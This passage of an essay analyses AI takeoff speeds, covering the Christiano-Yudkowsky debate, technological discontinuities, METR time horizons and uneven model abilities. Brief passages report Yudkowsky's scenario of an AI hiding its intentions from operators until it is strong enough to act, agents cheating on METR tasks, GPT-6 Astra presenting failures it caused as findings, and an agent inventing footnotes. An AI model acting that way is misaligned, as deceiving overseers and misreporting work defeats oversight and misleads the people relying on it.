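Bostrom also considered an AI that reaches human level before it has learned much. He started from TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. Suppose a much later successor could read as fast but with the comprehension of a ten-year-old. It would think faster and remember better than an adult but know far less, so it might be roughly human-level overall. Within a few weeks it could read the whole Library of Congress. It would then be at least weakly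 superintelligent, without any improvement in its algorithms.

This argument works only if the AI reaches human level without having read the library, or without having been able to understand it. Language models acquire their abilities by reading, since the main phase of their training is predicting human text. A model reads much of what people have published while it is still well below human level at most tasks. When a later model reaches human level, its performance already includes most of the benefit of the library.

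Part of the argument may still hold, because it depends on what an AI is "able to digest". A better learner might get more out of the same books, and it would still have private records and new publications to learn from. But these gains would probably come with each improvement in the model, rather than all at once after it reached human level.

The argument now fits emulation better than AI, because an emulation of an ordinary adult would begin with only what that adult had read. Bostrom noted that a fast emulation could accumulate knowledge more quickly than a person. That would help little if it forgot most of what it read, and speed is also a limit. If a book takes ten hours to read, an emulation running nonstop at five times human speed would finish twelve books a day and need more than 2,000 years to read a library of ten million. Copies could divide up the books, but then no single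 copy would know everything in the library.

### A slightly worse version first

The positive case for gradual progress comes mostly from Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated it at length in writing in September 2021. Christiano's central claim was that before the first world-changing AI, there will be systems that can do practically the same things, only less well. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the takeoff would have started with the weaker one.

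Christiano's reasons were largely economic. When a technology is valuable, many teams compete to improve it, and they soon find the easy gains. Large jumps happen where few people have been trying. He attributed the sudden progress in Go to a large laboratory taking over the problem from individual programmers. No newcomer could make a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars.

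Christiano did not expect the result to be leisurely. He described AI progress accelerating through doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, the total time would be

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

however many doublings there were, though physical limits would interrupt this long before the end.

Yudkowsky granted that there is always a precursor but denied that it is always useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not machines that flew a bit more slowly. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was a pile of uranium that could almost sustain a reaction. He asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. A precursor to a dangerous AI might likewise contain nearly all of its technology but have almost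 none of its effects, and it might come five days earlier instead of five years.

He thought competition would not prevent this, because investors don't cover every promising path. Many companies were spending billions on better software in 2015, but no other team of about fifteen people with that much specialized hardware was building a system like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Even if a trillion dollars went into AI, the design that mattered could be a strange prototype outside the mainstream.

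This is probably their main disagreement, and it is partly about markets. Christiano's argument is strong if many well-funded groups are working along the path that leads to powerful AI, but Yudkowsky's examples become more relevant if most of them have overlooked that path. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

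### How often technologies jump

Both men could cite examples, but how common are jumps in general? AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for technologies that might have leapt ahead and collected historical data on their performance. It sized each jump by Grace's measure, in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a metric that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

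They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 sudden jumps of at least ten years' progress, in 20 of the trends. Many of these depended on sparse data or a debatable choice of trend line. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Nuclear weapons were the most striking case in military technology, producing about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. However, they do not appear to have been a clear advance in cost-effectiveness, so whether an event counts as a jump can depend on the measure used.

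On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large and clear discontinuity in a given year, or roughly 1% per decade. AI Impacts' researchers went looking for jumps, so they regarded their frequencies as something like an upper bound for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey with looser criteria, counted "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Neither of AI Impacts' AI cases, chess ratings and the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, showed a jump of ten years or more, although the AlexNet comparison used only two years of earlier competition results.

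These counts make a leap far ahead of trend look unlikely, but AI could still jump past human level without one, because a year of progress can be very large. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the illustrative human range of six doublings takes about 22 months to cross, so a new system that crossed it in one step would be less than two years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity, although people would have seen no system between a weak beginner and a machine better than any expert.

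### What each side expected to see first

The 2021 exchange is useful because it produced some predictions about the years before human-level AI. Christiano roughly estimated that AI research and development then cost about $10 billion a year. Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, had just appeared, and he considered it almost useless in practice.

| Subject | Christiano's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation |
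|---|---|---|
| Investment | Rapid growth, eventually to something like trillions of dollars | Trillions seemed close to ruled out; rapid growth mainly if AI found huge profits that regulators could not block |
| Economic use | Steadily rising value in many industries, with revenue probably reaching trillions | Possibly some large industries, but little effect on world output because of regulation and slow adoption |
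| Coding assistants | Poor ones, then slightly better ones, with income perhaps doubling every year | No surprise at either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two |
| AI research | AI speeds it up gradually and substantially before the most powerful systems exist | A powerful prototype may appear although its predecessors were of little use for research |
| World output | A doubling in four years before the first doubling in one year | Roughly ordinary growth until the world ends abruptly |

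Christiano's predictions are easier to prove wrong than Yudkowsky's. He complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit when events such as AlphaGo surprised gradualists, but would not say beforehand what he expected. Yudkowsky replied that he was confident only about what happens after AI passes a critical point, and that progress before then could be turbulent. The two had trouble agreeing on a bet, partly because the clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be the end of the world.

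This affects how much later evidence can settle. Suppose smoothly improving coding assistants are 90% likely on Christiano's view and 50% likely on Yudkowsky's. If the assistants improve smoothly, the odds shift towards Christiano's view by a factor of 1.8 (90/50), and someone who began undecided between the two would end up about 64% confident in it. Repeated observations add to this only if they are reasonably independent, and several years of growth in one product are not. Heavy investment is a better test than smooth improvement because Yudkowsky came much closer to ruling it out.

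### Whether danger needs a jump

Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast takeoff is fairly likely, but they say their case for catastrophe does not depend on one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* states that their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. On this view, thresholds matter because governments that wait for AI to match people at everything might have almost no time left. Yudkowsky took the same position in 2021, when he wrote that even if early AI did double world output over four years, everyone would still die afterwards.

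AI Impacts suggests that some dangers arguably require a large discontinuity, in particular one group gaining a decisive advantage over everybody else, or a single deployment on which everything depends. If progress is gradual, planning for those outcomes becomes less important. But an AI that pursues the wrong goals could arise at any speed of progress.

The disagreement then depends on whether people can learn enough from weaker systems to make stronger ones safe. Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this by comparing an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators with a slightly more capable one that could hide all of it. The weaker AI has a reason to behave well and wait, while the stronger one has a reason to act. A small increase in ability could therefore change behaviour abruptly, and good results from testing the weaker AI would be misleading.

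A gradualist can accept this and still value the extra time. Researchers could use it to develop tests that don't rely on good behaviour, and governments might act on smaller incidents. Christiano said he cared a lot about the last six months before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky was not quite sure what he would do with those months, and was more pessimistic about other people noticing the danger at all.

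Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives advocates of emulation only limited support. If time near human level does little to make AI safe, gradual progress in AI is a weak reason to abandon emulation. But a slower emulation takeoff would then have little value for the same reason, and the case for emulation would have to rest on emulations' human motives and on people's long experience of human minds.

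## How smoothly language models have improved

The first dispute about jumps in language models was over whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better, with little improvement in between. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but performance rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, a new model might have any number of abilities that its predecessor lacked.

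### Jumps that came from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many of these jumps to how researchers had scored the tests. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under one of two scoring rules that give an answer either full credit or none. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3's sums were from the correct string of digits, the jump turned into steady improvement. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

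Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability a, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task correctly is a²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

Someone who tested only whole tasks would see a model go from nearly useless at a per-step success rate of 0.80 to fairly dependable at 0.99, but they could have anticipated the change by testing single steps.

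This shows only that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the underlying skill. The jump in the score can still matter, because a lot of useful work is all or nothing. One false step invalidates a proof, and an attack on a computer network that needs twenty steps fails if the nineteenth does. The result also doesn't show in advance which smooth quantity to watch, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about progress that looks gradual only in hindsight.

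How abrupt the change seems also depends on how often people test the system. If developers halved the error rate per step every year, starting from 10%, the chance of finishing the task would go from 12% to 36%, 60%, 78% and 88% in successive years. That is fast, but anyone testing the system annually would see the intermediate success rates.

Some changes inside models are abrupt even on a smooth measure. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that small language models develop components over a short period early in training that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Their average prediction error, which has no all-or-nothing threshold, shows a visible bump during the same period.

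Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small network learning to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorized its training examples. Much later, it quite suddenly began to get new examples right. When they examined how the network worked, they found that the mechanism for the general solution had been developing gradually well before scores on new examples improved.

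Real phase changes exist, at least in small models, but large models can still improve smoothly overall if they learn many skills at different times. If a model's overall score averages a thousand equally weighted skills, suddenly gaining one of them raises the average by only a tenth of a percentage point. The average would jump only if the model gained many skills at once.

### How METR measures a time horizon

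The longest-running attempt to measure AI progress on a human scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

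METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the time humans need for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For some tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

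The AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating, where an agent gets a passing score without doing the work. Finally, it fits a curve for each model, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

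The curve is smoother than performance on individual tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore partly an average over tasks a model has mastered and tasks it can't do at all. A new model might master a task that its predecessor always failed, with no stage of partial success.

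The curve also has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't really a separate measurement. METR (2026) noted in January that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

METR's tasks leave out much of what people do at work. They are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. Because the tasks are self-contained, the fair comparison is with a new hire or freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone who knew the project. Real jobs involve other people and unclear goals, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and on work that people judge as a whole. Other fields show similar exponential growth, though at very different absolute levels.

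### From two seconds to a working week

METR's estimates now range from GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, to models that can do tasks that take a person several days. The table combines results from different versions of the task set, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, Anthropic made the Claude models, and xAI made Grok.

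| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
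| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which listed them when METR published its GPT-5 result. They were close together, with GPT-5 only about 25% ahead of Grok 4. METR's later paper puts o3 at about 110 minutes, which gives some indication of how much a single estimate can change.

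The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task set with longer tasks. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information's account of the update, which Faisal (2026) relays in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
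|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, as estimated in 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| As reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days, the same as with the old set. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR (2026) reused its old estimates for all models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

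Progress has clearly sped up since 2019, but most of that acceleration had happened by mid-2025, and the pace seems to have increased only a little since then.

A forecast from this period shows how hard the trend is to use, even for people who know it well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a prediction she made on 14 January 2026, when the best measured model was Opus 4.5. Extrapolating the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put an 80% chance on the figure being below about 40 hours.

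Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. That was half of her forecast, with more than ten months left for the one doubling still needed. On 5 March she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, in November, is well above her first median and well below her second guess, although newer models have appeared since.

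Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest rate. She found the underlying task results more persuasive. The test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

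Cotra also doubted that METR's measure would keep making sense for much longer tasks. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are really many shorter tasks, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since workers benefit from understanding the whole project. To the extent that it does, a small further increase in the horizon could greatly increase what AI can get done, even if METR's measure had risen smoothly until then.

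### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. The research organization Epoch AI uses a model's results on them to fit a single score, while also estimating how difficult each benchmark is. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

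The leading score has risen at two fairly steady rates, the second faster than the first. Epoch AI first estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis separated out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their scores have risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

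The individual steps have been small. Among early reasoning models, the largest was about 6 points in three months, from o1-mini (136.6) to o1 (142.7). Gemini 2.5 Pro then added 2 points and o3 a little over 2 more. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported the score in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable because it put Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that it was one data point.

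Grace measures a step by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Fable 5.2's 5 points equal about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The step to o1 equals about nine months at the old rate of 8 points a year, though three of those months had passed anyway. AI Impacts looked for steps of at least ten years.

Leading models are often so close in capability that the index can barely rank them. Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. This is roughly what we would expect to see if many competing developers were making small improvements.

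Combining companies' scores can hide differences between them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 bend was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's line bent in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, and neither company's scores jumped.

The index depends on tests, as METR does. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

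### Doubts about the curves

Some critics deny that the growth is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. Such a curve steepens until its inflection point, then levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, and their curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did.

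Later models have risen above that curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best models around June 2025, when the curve inflects, had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so it would level off at three to four hours. Even the bottom of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. The curve's good fit was also less impressive than it looked, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, which gives the newest models far more weight than the early ones, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon.

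Their more interesting proposal is that overall ability comes from multiplying the contributions of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. Ability then grows roughly exponentially as long as each new technology arrives before the last one levels off. They identified two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, and put their inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. On this account, progress will slow unless somebody finds a third. The horizons reported in November 2026 show no slowdown yet, but that was only five months after the second inflection point, and Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast.

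This dispute is about where the curve goes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data and finds that they all match the past about equally well but predict very different futures. The competing curves are all smooth, so someone could be quite unsure whether AI will speed up or level off and still be fairly confident that it has not jumped so far.

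A deeper problem is that each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

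This may explain one of the more abrupt-looking stretches in METR's series. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released a year apart, both have horizons of 4 minutes, but the horizon then rises twelvefold in the 11 months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of that rise is across task lengths where Fithian found that extra length adds little difficulty, so a modest improvement in ability could have lengthened the horizon a lot.

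METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the details of the fitting. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. It had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new set includes longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still end their title by calling AI's abilities harder to measure.

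The human times are uncertain too, but METR treats each one as exact and leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for both. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

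If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. In that case, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR thinks, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

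Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that none of this describes real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam compared the 80% horizon on internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart by way of Epoch's index. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The gap was also widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October. This is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary employment. If anything, the slower progress on real work suggests that AI is improving in smaller steps than METR's chart implies.

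### Whether any release skipped the human range

No single release has crossed the human range on METR's measure. The illustrative range used earlier runs from tasks that take a person 15 minutes to tasks that take 16 hours, a factor of 64. The best models passed 15 minutes between March 2024 and February 2025 and reached roughly 16 hours around May 2026, so the crossing took between 15 and 26 months. The table has six models with horizons inside that range, and there were others.

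The largest step between neighbouring rows below that range was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a factor of nearly seven. At the old rate this would have taken about 19 months, but it took 12, so GPT-4 was perhaps seven months ahead of trend. Inside the range, the most striking step was from GPT-5.2, at 394 minutes, to Opus 4.6, which METR put at 870 minutes at the time. *AGI Progress Journal* calculated that this increase, a factor of 2.2 in 56 days, implied a doubling time of 49 days, but also that Opus 4.6 was within normal variation around the long-run trend. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 66 hours, the top of the confidence interval, it would have been about ten times GPT-5.2's, far short of a factor of 64.

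The answer is less clear under a narrower definition of the human range. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 reflects how much METR's professionals differed in speed, and the step to Opus 4.6 was about that size. The two factors don't measure quite the same thing, since a slow person may still finish a task. But if competent people are that close together in ability, as Yudkowsky thought, a model could pass from the bottom of the professional range to the top in a single ordinary release.

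Epoch's index can't show whether AI passes gradually through human level, because human level isn't marked on it. It shows only that successive record-holders have been separated by months' worth of progress. Both measures also average across many tasks. On a single task, a new model may well go from never succeeding to always succeeding, and so skip the human range on that task.

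## Uneven abilities and when human level is reached

The skills of an AI built from scratch pass human level at different times, so there is no single date when the AI as a whole does. The best language models of late 2026 are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which many writers call jaggedness. A brain emulation would reach human level on a single date, because it would gain all of the original person's abilities together and in the same proportions.

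### Three skills that cross at different times

Suppose an AI has three skills, each measured as a multiple of human level and doubling every year. Skill A reaches human level in year 0, skill B in year 4 and skill C in year 10, so in year t they are at 2ᵗ, 2ᵗ⁻⁴ and 2ᵗ⁻¹⁰ times human level.

| Year | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 1/64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 1 |

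Every skill improves continuously. But the first version that matches people at everything is already 64 times better than them at one skill and about 1,000 times better at another, so no version is only human-level at every skill.

When the AI reaches "human level" depends on the definition. One skill is at parity in year 0, most are by year 4, and all are by year 10. Averaging the three numbers doesn't give a single date either, since their ordinary mean reaches 1 after a year and a half and their geometric mean after four years and eight months.

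Real definitions of human level differ in the same way. Mollick (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026) asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". Davidson's takeoff ends only when AI can do all of the economy's cognitive tasks. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts by February 2026 on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

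The first skill's lead over human level at full parity depends on how many times it has doubled since crossing that level. If all three skills improved twice as fast, people would have five years between the first and last crossings instead of ten, but skill A would still finish 1,024 times above human level. If only skill A sped up, doubling twice a year, it would be about a million times above human level by year 10.

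These multiples assume a scale on which "twice as good" has a definite meaning. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale, because no available measure makes each extra unit represent the same amount of improvement. Some skills also have a ceiling, and a model that already gets every answer right can't double its score. So the example reliably shows the order of events, but its factor of 1,000 is only an illustration.

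For an emulation, each row of the table would have the same number in every column. A copy of a good lawyer who is bad at arithmetic would have the same strengths and weaknesses, and running it ten times faster would speed up its legal work and its arithmetic equally. People's abilities are uneven too, but everyone has a lifetime's experience of how human strengths and weaknesses go together.

### How uneven the models are

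AI systems now score at or near the maximum on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments it must explore, the model was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Which model leads also depends on the skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that when the model set Epoch's record in mathematics, it was still 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

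The same kinds of model have been much weaker at some other tasks. In January, METR noted that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. In February, Epoch AI gave the rate for both kinds of task as about two doublings a year, which put visual computer use roughly three years behind software. If both had kept growing at the same rate, an AI that had just learned to do a day's work on screen could have done programming tasks 40 to 100 times as long. This is the closest thing to a measured version of the three-skills example, and the gap is smaller than in that example but still large.

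That gap may have narrowed since. Epoch now has models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen, and the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty the best model won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top players, so even in a single video game there is no one date when AI reaches human level.

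In the October round of Epoch's test on its own staff's work, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

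The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

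In Hong's November round, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard too.

The test is better at finding gaps than at showing how much of the job AI can already do, because Epoch drops tasks between rounds once AI has mastered them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. AI could therefore keep failing the test even after it had mastered almost all of the job's tasks.

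The standard is also well above the human baseline. A representative adult would presumably fail most of Epoch's tasks too, so failing them doesn't put a model below that adult, though some other failures do. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, a tedious job that most computer users could manage. One agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

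### Work that a program can't check

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgment and can't be graded by a program. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. METR called the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, as quoted in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

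The same article states that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. This is consistent with METR's own wording if a design can narrowly pass the threshold without being worth adopting. But METR's wording shows the trend better, because it places the best models close to the threshold and indicates that they have moved towards it within a year.

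Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had few tasks of this kind, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates. Nobody can therefore yet draw a trend line for judgment like the one for software. OpenAI reported a similar gap between its employees' real work and METR's original, checkable tasks.

Mollick's experience with Fable 5.2 gives some idea of what is missing. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, which he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week website with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick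 pointed it out, but the model had not noticed any of them.

### A longer passage or a bottleneck

Uneven abilities might make the passage through human level longer and safer. If each missing skill needs its own work, people will spend years with systems that are superhuman in some respects and deficient in others. People can learn to defend computer networks against AI, for example, while AI still needs a person to plan its research.

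Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that once developers had used most of the open web, they had to improve models piece by piece. To make a model good at a niche in healthcare or finance, they may have to collect and clean data for that niche. To teach it to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng expected this work to continue for many more years.

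Ho's experience at Epoch suggested that the list of missing skills might also be longer than it seems. If AI learned to write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would then be asking a good follow-up question during the recording. People often don't notice such obstacles until they reach them. Ho therefore thought that forecasts that reduce a job to one difficult task will usually give too early a date.

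The alternative is that one missing skill holds back all the others, so that supplying it releases a great deal of ability at once. Suppose AI does a share s of a project's work 1,000 times as fast as people could, while people do the rest at their usual speed, and the stages have to follow one another. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/1,000)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of the whole project |
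|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times |
| 100% | 1,000 times |

If AI does its share of the work about a thousand times faster than people, automating the first half of the work doubles the overall speed, while automating the last hundredth multiplies it by eleven. Most of the acceleration would therefore come at the end, even if automation advanced by the same small amount every month.

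The calculation assumes that AI does the last task extremely well and quickly as soon as it can do it at all. In the three-skills example, AI instead improves gradually at the weakest skill, C, which doubles once a year both before and after year 10. If useful output depends on the weakest skill, it doesn't surge when AI reaches full parity, despite skill A's enormous lead.

A burst requires a sudden improvement in skill C. If a new training method raised C from 1 to 1,000 in year 10, output would leap from 1 to 64, where skill B would become the limit. So a bottleneck is most dangerous if a single improvement can remove it quickly and no other skill is nearly as weak. Ho's shifting obstacles are some reason to doubt the second condition.

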